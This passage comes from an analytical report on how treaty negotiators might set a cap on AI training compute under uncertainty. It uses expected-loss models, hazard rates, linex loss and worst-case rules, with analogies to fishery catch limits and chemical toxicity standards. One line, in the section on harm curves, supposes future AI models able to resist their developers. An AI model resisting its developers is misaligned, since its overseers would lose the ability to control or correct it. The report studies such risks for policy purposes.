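In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a patient planner gives almost full weight to the extra years of life and to the larger population they support. Two people who care a great deal about the distant future can therefore disagree sharply about the risk worth taking if only one believes AI will extend lives permanently.

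### Whether future generations count

So far, V includes only benefits and losses to people now alive. Bostrom restricts his paper to their interests and leaves future generations for later work. Haggstrom finds this surprising, since much of Bostrom's earlier writing was about the vast number of people who might live in the far future. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

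Taken literally, that claim makes humanity's future worth at least 10¹⁶ lives. With the other inputs unchanged, R is about 400 million and the cap is about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A single H100 chip performs that many operations in twenty seconds, so the treaty would effectively ban all training. The result also depends on the part of the distribution below a probability of one in a hundred million, which no expert can judge.

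Counting only some future people has a milder effect. Jones (2025) calculates that the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of US output each year for ten years, in a baseline that excludes future generations. Adding one generation as large as today's, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American, triples the value at stake and raises the best spending to 29.5%. Tripling V in the worked case raises R from 320 to 960 and lowers the cap from 3 × 10²² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

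Defenders of the narrower view argue that it better matches how governments behave. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom says governments spend much less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on amenities for people now alive. One of his critics accepts that governments care less about future people, but thinks this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it supports giving future generations some weight, though it doesn't settle how much. Jones also notes that his calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people feel that extinction is worse.

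Counting only living people in V doesn't make any particular risk acceptable. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept higher risks.

A cap that is too low could also harm future generations. A delay of five years hardly matters to them, but Bostrom warns that a temporary halt could become permanent. Suppose that each order of magnitude of undershoot adds a 0.1% chance that the world never gets advanced AI, and that never getting it would halve the value of the future. Then a includes 0.05% of V, while b is still 2% of V. R therefore can't exceed 40, however large V is, so the cap should be no lower than about 10²⁴ FLOP. People who give enormous weight to the future should therefore care a great deal about whether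 the treaty can be loosened.

### How likely harm is once the onset is passed

This was the most active of the disputes in late 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the right choices by those who build and govern AI can make the risk very small. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow development but opposes a pause, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

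In one worked example, the AI Futures Project gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Gan (2026) builds an economic model on this judgement in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In one of Gan's scenarios, developers devote more time and compute to safety research, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't convert the lost services and the risk into a common unit, which a cost ratio requires.

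To get p from these totals, we have to spread each one over a range of compute. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in the next small step, given that none has happened yet. A total probability P corresponds to an accumulated hazard of −ln(1 − P), which is 1.39 for 75% and 0.083 for 8%. Suppose the climb takes four orders of magnitude of training compute with fixed algorithms, as Davidson guessed for a similar stretch, and the hazard is spread evenly. Each order of magnitude then adds a hazard of 0.35 or 0.021, which is a probability of about 29% or 2%.

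The next table includes a much lower probability, 0.1%, to represent someone who agrees with Amodei, though he gives no figure. All three rows use V = $80,000 trillion and a = $5 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe per order of magnitude of overshoot | R | Cap in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2% | 320 | 3 × 10²² |
| 29% | 4,700 | 9 × 10²⁰ |

Even the optimist gets an R well above 1 if the catastrophe would kill everyone. With these inputs, the cap would be near 10²⁸ FLOP only if the chance of catastrophe were about 0.006% per order of magnitude, or if the benefits were much larger than $1 trillion a year.

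The probability also depends on how fast developers go. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three laboratories that race to a given level of capability in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each is held to the same limit on the compute it puts into making AI more capable, reaching that level takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan also reports results for a full-speed risk of 25%. But if the model is even roughly right, a treaty that sets safety rules for training below the cap could lower p, and negotiators could then justify a higher cap.

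### How accurate R has to be

Every input to R is uncertain, and because the inputs are multiplied together, an error of a given factor matters equally in any of them. Doubling p has the same effect on R as doubling V or halving B. Measured in standard deviations, however, the cap moves slowly with R. Raising R eightyfold, from 4 to 320, moves the cap by 3.8 orders of magnitude, which is less than two standard deviations.

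That is still a factor of six thousand in FLOP, so expected loss is a better measure of accuracy. Suppose R is really 4. If negotiators use 2, they set the cap at 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the expected loss is 9% above the lowest possible. If they use 8, they set it at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the loss is 6% above the lowest possible. If R is really 320, an error of a factor of two in either direction raises the expected loss by less than 4%. Negotiators therefore have little reason to argue over whether a year of AI progress is worth $1 trillion or $2 trillion.

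Larger errors in R do matter, and underestimating R is worse than overestimating it. If R is really 4, using 40 raises the expected loss by 44%, but using 0.4 more than doubles it. The difference is even greater when the choice is between assuming 100 million deaths (R = 4) and eight billion (R = 320). Basing the cap on 320 when R is really 4 roughly doubles the expected loss, but basing it on 4 when R is really 320 multiplies the loss by twelve. Negotiators who can narrow R only to within a factor of ten should therefore lean towards the top of their range.

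## Checking how harm grows once the cap is too high

The critical-fractile rule assumes that each order of magnitude of overshoot adds the same harm. Harm may not grow that way. If the first model past the onset can already do all the damage there is to do, a cap that is slightly too high is as bad as one that is far too high. Or the first dangerous models might be fairly easy to contain, with harm growing faster the further training runs go past the onset. In either case the cost ratio no longer fixes the percentile, and negotiators need a different condition for the best cap. (The caps in this section are worked here from illustrative inputs. They use the central distribution unless the text gives another.)

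### A catastrophe with a fixed cost

Suppose that a cap above the onset costs a fixed amount K, whether it overshoots by a hair or by five orders of magnitude. K is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, multiplied by the chance that passing the onset leads to one. Undershooting still costs a per order of magnitude, so the expected loss is

L(c) = a × E[max(D − c, 0)] + K × F(c)

Now raise the cap from c to c + h. If danger begins above the new cap, the loss falls by ah, as before. If danger begins below the old cap, nothing changes, because the treaty already permits the catastrophe. That leaves the sliver between the two caps, which was negligible when harm was linear. Danger begins there with a probability of about f(c) × h, and the loss then rises by the whole of K. The slope is therefore

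L′(c) = K × f(c) − a × (1 − F(c))

and it is zero where

f(c) / (1 − F(c)) = a / K

The left side is again a hazard rate, but for the onset of danger instead of a catastrophe. Negotiators should stop raising the cap when this rate reaches a/K. If the catastrophe is as bad as giving up ten orders of magnitude of safe training, K/a is 10, and they should stop at a hazard rate of 0.1 per order of magnitude.

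In the central example, this happens at 25.47, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the 10th percentile. A cost ratio of 9 gives nearly the same cap by coincidence. With K/a = 10, the cap is 26.31, near the 5th percentile, if the standard deviation is 1, and 25.10, at the 17th percentile, if it is 3. The costs are the same in all three cases, but a step of a given size contains less probability when the distribution is wider, so negotiators can go to a higher percentile before the next step becomes too risky.

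This weakens the earlier conclusion that wider uncertainty calls for a lower cap. With a fixed cost and K/a = 10, the cap falls to about 25.05 as the standard deviation grows to 3.5, then rises. The hazard condition also depends on the scale on which benefits grow evenly. If they grow evenly on some other scale g, a × g′(c) replaces a, and g′ doesn't cancel as it did in the critical-fractile rule.

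Economists know this condition from work on tipping points. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes a growing literature in which planners know only a threshold's probability distribution. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner controlling a stock, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide, that triggers a catastrophe if it exceeds an unknown level. When the catastrophe follows at once, the planner stops where the marginal gain equals the hazard rate times the damage, a result they trace to Tsur and Zemel (1994). Their planner learns along the way, while a treaty body sets its cap in advance, but the condition is the same because, when the harm is fixed, one more step matters only if the threshold has not already been crossed.

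For the same reason, a record of safe training runs has less effect than it does under the critical-fractile rule. Ruling out danger below a level s does not change the hazard rate above s, because that rate already assumes that danger has not begun. If negotiators are certain that every run up to Grok 4's 26.7 was safe, they gain nothing from a cap below 26.7. But the hazard rate at 26.7 is 0.22, more than twice the 0.1 at which they should stop, so they should not go higher either. The best cap is therefore 26.7, whereas the critical-fractile rule gave 27.13 with a cost ratio of 9. Liski and Salanié likewise find that a planner who inherits a stock above the stopping point, and knows that it is safe, should hold it there unless the stock's ordinary costs are a reason to reduce it.

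Their main model adds a delay between triggering a catastrophe and suffering it, so the planner cannot tell whether one is already under way. If the damage hardly depends on the size of the stock, a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably coming should take more risk, because holding back would achieve little. If the damage rises steeply with the stock, the planner should cut back first, and can let the stock grow again later if nothing happens. Similarly, a negotiator who suspects that existing models have already set a catastrophe in motion should treat that suspicion as a reason to tighten the cap only if smaller training runs would make the catastrophe less severe or less likely.

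### Flat and uneven hazard rates

Writing the slope of the expected loss in another way shows when the condition can mislead:

L′(c) = (1 − F(c)) × [K × hazard rate − a]

The bracket changes from negative to positive only where the hazard rate is rising, so the condition marks a minimum only there. Where the hazard rate is falling, the condition marks a local maximum. A normal distribution's hazard rate rises from almost zero without limit, so the condition has exactly one solution, which is the best cap. The same holds for many other textbook distributions. A hazard rate never falls if the logarithm of the density is concave, and *Log-concave probability and its applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2005) lists which common distributions have this property.

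If the hazard rate is constant, the best policy is either no cap or a cap at the lowest level where danger could begin. Suppose negotiators think that danger cannot begin below 10²⁴ FLOP, and that above it the hazard rate is a constant 0.1 per order of magnitude. If K/a is 9, each tenfold increase above 10²⁴ gains a and adds 0.9a in expected harm, so the best policy is no cap. If K/a is 11, each increase adds 1.1a in expected harm, so the cap belongs at 10²⁴. Negotiators could easily hold this belief, since it amounts to thinking that each tenfold increase is as likely as the last to be the dangerous one, if all the earlier ones were safe.

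Engineers face the same problem when they decide whether to replace a machine part before it breaks. Early replacement makes sense when a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the failure rate strictly increases with age (Fox, 1965, *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*). If the failure rate is constant, a working old part is no more likely to fail than a new one, so replacing it early wastes money.

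An uneven hazard rate is more likely in practice, because it can arise when experts disagree. In the earlier example, one group centres danger-onset compute at 26 and the other at 32. When their probabilities are averaged, the hazard rate rises to 0.142 near 26.8, falls to 0.126 near 28.5 as the first group's probability runs out, and then rises again.

| K/a | Where the hazard rate equals a/K (log10 FLOP) | Best cap (log10 FLOP) |
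|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29.47 | 29.47 |
| 7.5 | 25.94, 27.77 and 29.18 | 25.94 |
| 8 | 25.61 | 25.61 |

Raising K/a from 7 to 8 lowers the best cap from 3 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the critical-fractile rule, raising R from 7 to 8 would lower the cap by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

At K/a = 7.5 the expected loss has two local minima, at 25.94 and 29.18, with a local maximum between them at 27.77. Someone who started with a very high cap and lowered it until the expected loss stopped falling would stop at 29.18 and miss the better cap at 25.94, which is more than a thousand times lower. Plotting the expected loss over the whole range of possible caps avoids this mistake.

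The plot would also show that the two minima are nearly equal. If the loss from setting the cap one order of magnitude too low counts as 1, the expected loss is 5.28 at the lower cap and 5.31 at the higher one, and it never exceeds 5.34 in between. With these beliefs and a fixed cost, the calculation gives little reason to prefer either cap, even though they are three orders of magnitude apart. Evidence about which group is right would be much more useful than a better estimate of K.

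Inventory textbooks avoid the problem by assuming convex costs, meaning that each extra unit of error costs at least as much as the one before. McGraw Hill's *Derivation of the Optimal Policy for the Stochastic Single-Period Model* derives a single best stock level if the costs of shortage and excess are both convex. A fixed cost K isn't convex, because even the smallest overshoot incurs all of K and any further overshoot adds nothing.

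### Harm that accelerates

The linear-exponential loss, or linex loss, describes harm that grows faster than the overshoot. Hal Varian introduced it in 1975, and Arnold Zellner worked out its use in Bayesian estimation in 1986. If x = c − D is the error, positive for an overshoot, the loss is

β × (e^(αx) − αx − 1)

Here β sets the overall size of the loss and α sets how lopsided it is. For positive α, the exponential term dominates when the cap is too high and the linear term dominates when it is far too low. With β = 1, *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) gives a loss of 20.3 for overestimating by four units when α is 0.8, and 49.6 when α is 1. It gives a loss of only 3.0 for underestimating by four units when α is 1.

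To find the best cap, take the expected value of the loss:

L(c) = β × (e^(αc) × E[e^(−αD)] − α × (c − E[D]) − 1)

Its slope is αβ × (e^(αc) × E[e^(−αD)] − 1), which is zero where

c* = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αD)]

The slope increases with c, so this is the only minimum. For a normal distribution, E[e^(−αD)] equals e^(−α × mean + α² × SD²/2), where SD is the standard deviation. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −α gives

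c* = mean − α × SD²/2

In the central example, SD² is 4, so α = 1 gives a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and α = 2 gives 10²⁴.

The marginal cost of an overshoot of x orders of magnitude is e^(αx) times that of an undershoot of the same size. With α = 1, this ratio is 2.7 for an error of one order of magnitude and 20 for an error of three. With α = 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), harm from a large overshoot grows tenfold with each order of magnitude, in proportion to FLOP. The cap is then 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the cap for a constant cost ratio of 99.

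The linex cap falls with the square of the standard deviation, so uncertainty affects it more than it affects the critical-fractile cap. The next table gives caps on the log10 scale, with their percentiles in brackets.

| How harm grows | SD 1 | SD 2 | SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, R = 9 | 26.72 (10%) | 25.44 (10%) | 24.16 (10%) |
| Fixed cost, K/a = 10 | 26.31 (5%) | 25.47 (10%) | 25.10 (17%) |
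| Linex, α = 1 | 27.50 (31%) | 26.00 (16%) | 23.50 (7%) |

As uncertainty grows, the best percentile for the cap rises if every overshoot does the same harm, and falls if harm accelerates with the size of the overshoot. With a wide distribution, the cap can overshoot by several orders of magnitude, and linex loss penalizes such overshoots heavily. With a narrow one, the linex cap stays close to the mean, where squared loss would put it. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) finds that linex and squared loss give the same estimate to a first approximation, differing only in a term that shrinks quickly as data accumulate. No such data exist for the compute level at which danger begins, so the two caps may differ by several orders of magnitude.

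Choosing α is harder. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) reports that researchers have asked experts for a value, searched a grid for the value with the lowest expected loss, or fixed a plausible value in advance, and it describes the question as still open. A grid search wouldn't help with a cap, because α expresses how bad large overshoots are, and picking the value with the lowest expected loss would ignore that.

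Linex loss also treats a very small overshoot as no worse than a very small undershoot. This is why α = 1 gives a higher cap than a constant cost ratio of 9 in the central example, even though its harm accelerates. Negotiators who believe that overshooting is worse from the start can keep the linear cost of undershooting and let the marginal cost of overshooting begin at b and grow as b × e^(αx). The best cap then satisfies

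b × E[e^(α(c − D)), counted only when D < c] = a × (1 − F(c))

With b/a = 9 and α = 1, the cap is 10^24.34, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the cap for linear harm with the same initial ratio b/a. If harm grows without limit and the probability of very early onsets doesn't fall fast enough to offset that growth, the expected loss may not exist.

### Squared errors and expectiles

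*A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) calculates the best order when shortages and surpluses are equally costly but the loss grows as a power of the error. For exponentially distributed demand, the best order is the mean if the power is 2, 1.3 times the mean if it is 3, and 3.3 times the mean if it is 10. The critical-fractile rule, which corresponds to a power of 1, gives 0.69 times the mean. Since the costs are equal in every case, the differences come entirely from the shape of the loss.

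When the two directions have different weights and the power is 2, the loss is the asymmetric squared loss. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) sets it beside the pinball and linex losses as a standard way to penalise one direction more heavily. If the loss is a × (D − c)² for an undershoot and b × (c − D)² for an overshoot, the slope of the expected loss is zero where

a × E[max(D − c, 0)] = b × E[max(c − D, 0)]

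The solution is an expectile, which generalises the mean as a percentile generalises the median. It balances the average sizes of the two errors, whereas the critical-fractile rule balances their chances. With b/a = 9, the average undershoot must be nine times the average overshoot, which puts the cap at 26.28, or 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the 19th percentile and about seven times the linear cap. The cap is higher because squaring adds weight to large errors in both directions, and large undershoots are much more common than large overshoots at a low cap.

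Evidence about very late onsets also changes the expectile. When the two expert groups centre their distributions at 26 and 32, the expectile for b/a = 9 is 25.9. If the second group moves its centre to 40, the expectile rises to 27.1, while the 10th percentile hardly changes. This rise would make sense only if each further order of magnitude of lost compute did more damage than the one before. That is hard to believe for a temporary cap, because developers could not use the tenth order of magnitude for many years.

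### Harm in models of AI risk

Published models of AI risk use several of these shapes, and none of them is based on measurements. Gan, whose pacing scenarios supplied some of the earlier estimates, distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each unit of capability gained, so it depends on how far developers advance, not how fast.

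A marginal cost per order of magnitude of overshoot describes step hazard fairly well. It describes state hazard less well, because that harm depends on how long the dangerous models stay in use. The earlier formula R = (p × V)/(B × Y) holds p constant, so doubling the number of years Y halves R. But if half of p is state hazard that grows in proportion to time, doubling Y reduces R by only a quarter.

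In the model of racing laboratories, Gan measures capability on an index that runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. The hazard per unit of capability rises exponentially along the index, and state and step hazard contribute equally to it at full speed. The hazard is nine times as high at the end as at the start because Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half.

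This exponential rise resembles linex loss, but a catastrophe can happen only once, so its probability must level off. If the total chance of catastrophe over the whole index is 75%, the four quarters of the index add about 12, 17, 22 and 23 percentage points. If the total is 25%, they add 3, 4, 7 and 11 points, and the acceleration continues to the end. Expected harm is the value at stake multiplied by this probability, so it accelerates at first and then flattens if the total risk is high.

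Gan's index measures capability, so using it to set a compute cap requires a conversion. The earlier calculation spread the 75% risk of catastrophe evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, which gave a 29% chance for each and a cap of 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If each quarter of the index instead corresponds to one order of magnitude, the first order of magnitude adds only a 12% chance, and the cap is about three times as high. The early part of the harm curve matters most here because, at such a low percentile, most overshoots would be smaller than one order of magnitude. Spreading the total risk evenly therefore makes the cap too strict if the danger grows slowly at first.

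*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes a different curve. In its model of two competing firms, there is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. The risk may jump as soon as that firm crosses the threshold, and each further step adds no more risk than the one before. During a pause, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

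A jump followed by further growth seems plausible for biological weapons, since a single model that can guide a novice is enough for an attack and better models would help more people do worse things. The simplest version has a fixed cost K and a constant marginal cost b, and the best cap satisfies

K × f(c) + b × F(c) = a × (1 − F(c))

With K/a = 10 and b/a = 9, the cap is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (24.69 on the log₁₀ scale). Either cost alone would give a cap of roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For loss of control, it is easier to defend a curve in which harm grows slowly at first, because the first models able to resist their developers may do so poorly. A treaty that covers both dangers needs a separate harm curve for each, and the expected losses can be added before choosing the cap.

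The next table lists the condition for each kind of harm. All the examples use the central distribution, and the loss from undershooting is *a* per order of magnitude except in the linex and squared cases.

| How harm grows with the overshoot | Condition for the best cap | Example | Cap (log10 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount per order of magnitude | F(c) = a/(a + b) | b/a = 9 | 25.44 |
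| All at once | f(c)/(1 − F(c)) = a/K, where the hazard rate is rising | K/a = 10 | 25.47 |
| With a jump, then by the same amount per order of magnitude | K × f(c) + b × F(c) = a × (1 − F(c)) | K/a = 10, b/a = 9 | 24.69 |
| Slowly at first, then exponentially (linex) | c = mean − α × SD²/2, for a normal distribution | α = 1 | 26.00 |
| Exponentially, from an initial marginal cost b | b × E[e^(α(c − D)), counted only when D < c] = a × (1 − F(c)) | b/a = 9, α = 1 | 24.34 |
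| As the square of the error, in both directions | Average undershoot = (b/a) × average overshoot | b/a = 9 | 26.28 |
| In any other way, or all at once with an uneven hazard rate | Lowest point on a plot of the expected loss | Two expert groups, K/a = 7.5 | 25.94 |

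## Setting the cap when probabilities or costs cannot be agreed

Delegations may accept an average and a spread for danger-onset compute but reject any particular curve. Or they may agree on a distribution and still refuse to put a price on lives or growth, which leaves them without a cost ratio R. They can set a cap in either case. (The caps in this section are worked here. They use a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2 on the log10 scale unless the text gives other values.)

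### Scarf's worst-case rule

If negotiators agree only on the mean, the standard deviation and R, they can use a rule from the economist Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. For each possible cap, they find the largest expected loss under any distribution with the agreed mean and standard deviation. They then choose the cap for which this largest loss is smallest.

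Let U be the average undershoot. Overshoot minus undershoot always equals c − D, so the average overshoot is U + c − mean, and the expected loss is

(a + b) × U + b × (c − mean)

The opponent can change only U. The undershoot is half the sum of |D − c| and D − c, and the average of |D − c| can't exceed the square root of the average of (D − c)², which is SD² + (mean − c)². This gives the bound from which *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) derives Scarf's result:

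U ≤ ½ × [√(SD² + (mean − c)²) + mean − c]

Putting the bound into the loss and setting the slope to zero gives

c* = mean + (SD/2) × (√(1/R) − √R)

For R = 9, the cap is 25.33 on the log₁₀ scale, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 25.44 that a normal distribution gives. The worst-case distribution for this cap has only two possible values, equally far above and below it on the log scale: danger begins at 10²² FLOP with a probability of 10% and at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with a probability of 90%. The expected loss is then 6, in units of one order of magnitude of undershoot, compared with 3.51 when the distribution is normal and the cap is the best one for it.

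For R = 99, the normal distribution gives a cap of 10^23.35 FLOP, while Scarf's rule gives 10^18.15, which a single H100 chip performs in less than half an hour. The opponent now puts a 1% probability on danger beginning at about 10⁸ FLOP, which a laptop performs in well under a second. For R = 999, Scarf's rule gives a cap of less than one operation.

Nobody believes that such small computations are dangerous, so negotiators would add a floor below which danger cannot begin. In the equivalent inventory problem, demand can't be negative, and Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) find in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* that a vendor with a low enough critical fractile should order nothing. The equivalent for a compute cap is to set it at the floor. This happens whenever the floor is higher than mean − SD × √R, which is 10²² FLOP for R = 9 and about 10⁸ FLOP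 for R = 99. With R = 99, any realistic floor is above that threshold, so the cap equals the negotiators' own guess about the lowest possible onset.

### How much depends on the lower tail

A less extreme comparison uses ordinary distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. The uniform distribution gives equal probability to every value in a range. Student's t with three degrees of freedom looks like a normal distribution with a sharper peak and fatter tails. The caps are on the log10 scale.

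| Cost ratio R | Uniform | Normal | Student's t | Scarf's rule, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.27 | 26.65 | 27.12 | 26.85 |
| 9 | 25.23 | 25.44 | 26.11 | 25.33 |
| 99 | 24.61 | 23.35 | 22.76 | 18.15 |
| 999 | 24.54 | 21.82 | 16.21 | −3.58 |

At R = 9, the three ordinary distributions give caps within one order of magnitude of each other. At R = 999, the caps differ by more than eight orders of magnitude because the distributions, which have the same mean and standard deviation, put different amounts of probability far below the mean. The chance that danger begins below 10²⁰ FLOP is zero for the uniform distribution, 0.003% for the normal and 0.3% for Student's t. No expert can tell a chance of 0.003% from one of 0.3% for an event with no past record. So when the cost ratio is high, the cap depends on the part of the distribution that people know least about.

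Summarising uncertainty by a standard deviation also affects the cap. Das and colleagues instead use the average of demand raised to some power α, and *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) extends Scarf's approach to a wider class of measures of spread. Das and colleagues find that, for high critical fractiles, the best worst-case order is also the best order for a distribution whose tail falls off roughly as a power law with exponent α. By the same reasoning, when R is already high, raising it tenfold multiplies the distance between the mean and the cap by about 3.2 if negotiators agree on a standard deviation (α = 2), but by only about 1.8 if they agree on the average fourth power of the error. A treaty body that wants to use a worst-case rule should therefore ask experts about the tail as well as the standard deviation.

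### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

The usual objection is that the opponent is unrealistic. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who argue that a two-point distribution is an implausible forecast of demand and that a decision made to guard against it may do badly in more likely situations. The 10⁸ FLOP example supports this objection.

Das and colleagues reply that what matters in practice is the order, not the distribution used to find it. Scarf's order is also the best one for a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, Student's t with two degrees of freedom, whose tails are so fat that its variance is infinite. Someone who sets a cap by Scarf's rule is therefore doing the same as someone who applies the critical-fractile rule to that distribution:

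F(c) = ½ × [1 + (c − mean) / √(SD² + (c − mean)²)]

At c = 25.33, this gives exactly 10%. So believing that extreme onsets are much more likely than a normal distribution allows is enough to justify the rule, even without assuming an opponent. Das and colleagues also mixed a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into ordinary ones. At high critical fractiles, the worst-case order then did better than the order based on the ordinary distribution alone.

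Another reply is that the caution often adds little to the expected loss. Scarf found that the orders his rule gives stayed close to those for roughly normal demand at critical fractiles from 5% to 95%, which for a cap means an R of up to 19. If the central normal distribution is right and R is 9, using Scarf's cap raises the expected loss by about 0.1%.

Neither reply justifies using the rule at R = 99. If the normal distribution is right, Scarf's cap raises the expected loss by 85%. But even against the opponent, the normal cap's worst-case loss is only 27% above the lowest achievable.

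| Cap for R = 99 | Extra expected loss if the normal distribution is right | Extra loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23.35 (normal) | 0% | 27% |
| 10²² | 14% | 12% |
| 10^18.15 (Scarf) | 85% | 0% |

A cap of 10²² FLOP comes within 15% of the best result by either standard. Delegations that disagree about the tail could settle on a cap near that level without deciding who is right, which seems a better use of Scarf's method than adopting the cap it produces outright.

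### Choosing a percentile directly

If negotiators have a distribution but no cost ratio, they can choose the percentile directly. US fisheries regulators have done this for years. A 2006 law requires annual catch limits that prevent overfishing of each managed stock, which means fishing it at a higher rate than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. Applying that rate to the current stock gives the overfishing limit, in tonnes. The size of the stock can only be estimated, so managers choose a probability, called P* ("P-star"), that the permitted catch will exceed the true limit, and then calculate the catch that gives that probability.

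Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008), in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, demonstrated the method on gag, a grouper caught off the southeastern United States. They simulated 10,000 versions of the stock with different numbers and ages of fish, and drew the survival of young fish at random. They also treated the maximum safe fishing rate as uncertain, basing its distribution partly on data from similar species, and allowed for fishers missing the target catch. They tried a catch, calculated the probability of overfishing, and adjusted the catch until this probability equalled P*.

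The Pacific Fishery Management Council, one of eight regional councils that set catch limits, built its distribution from the record of past estimates. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, compared 81 assessments of 17 stocks. In 15 assessments of Pacific whiting made over 18 years, estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Across all the stocks, successive assessments differed by about twice the error that a typical assessment reported for itself. Ralston and colleagues call this larger figure a lower bound.

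If experts underestimate their uncertainty about danger-onset compute by the same factor, a stated standard deviation of 2 should be 4, and the cap for R = 9 falls from 25.44 to 22.87. A treaty body could make a similar check by measuring how far successive forecasts of the same onset have moved, after adjusting them all to the algorithms of one date.

### Which percentiles regulators choose

With the spread that Ralston and colleagues measured, a P* of 40% means setting the catch 9% below the best estimate of the overfishing limit. The council doubles the spread for stocks with less data and doubles it again for those with the least, so the same P* gives reductions of about 17% and 31%. Ralston and colleagues report that the International Whaling Commission sets its catch limits for baleen whales near the 40th percentile, and that US rules on killing marine mammals start from the 20th percentile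 of the latest estimate of their numbers. Shertzer and colleagues tried values from 5% to 30% for gag. The Gulf Council's *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* (2011) calculates P* from a table based on how much scientists know about the stock.

Federal guidelines cap P* at 50%. Shertzer and colleagues explain that P* has to stay below that figure because, at 50%, managers should expect overfishing in half of all years. The statute makes the guidelines advisory, without the force of law, as the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) acknowledged when it proposed them. They still matter because, under NOAA Fisheries' *50 CFR 600.305* (2018), the Secretary of Commerce decides whether the objectives and measures the councils propose are consistent with the national standards in the law.

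When scientists can't build a probability distribution, some fishery councils use a fixed margin instead. The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) gives the Mid-Atlantic version, which bases the catch on 75% of the maximum safe fishing rate. A fixed margin is simple, but it gives the least protection when uncertainty is greatest. If catch is proportional to the fishing rate, a 25% reduction leaves a 21% chance of overfishing for the Pacific council's best-studied stocks and a 42% chance for its least-studied ones. A treaty that set its compute cap a fixed factor below the best guess would have the same problem.

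Evaluations of P* are mixed. In the projections for gag, a lower P* reduced the catch at first, but the stock then grew faster and the difference in catch shrank. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* finds that the choice of P* alone does not give managers enough information about a rule's risks. One reason is that P* limits how often the catch is too high, but not by how much. Grimm (2026), in *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data*, reports that a record 96% of US stocks were not subject to overfishing in 2025. That is encouraging, but catch limits came in alongside other measures, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the success is due to P*.

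If a fishery applies a P* of 10% every year and each year's outcome is independent, the chance of overfishing at least once in five years is 41%. The risk from a compute cap held for five years wouldn't accumulate in this way, because danger-onset compute for the algorithms of one date is a single unknown quantity, not a new draw each year.

### The 5% standard for chemicals

Regulators of toxic chemicals choose a lower percentile. Laboratories measure the concentration at which a chemical harms each of several species, and scientists fit a curve, the species sensitivity distribution, to the results. The 5th percentile of that curve, or HC5, is the concentration that harms the most sensitive 5% of species. *Derivation of a Freshwater Quality Benchmark and an Ecological Risk Assessment* traces the method to a proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1978. The 5% is a default.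 *Use of the Species Sensitivity Distribution Approach to Derive Ecological Threshold* describes how assessors then divide HC5 by an "assessment factor" to get a concentration they predict will have no effect.

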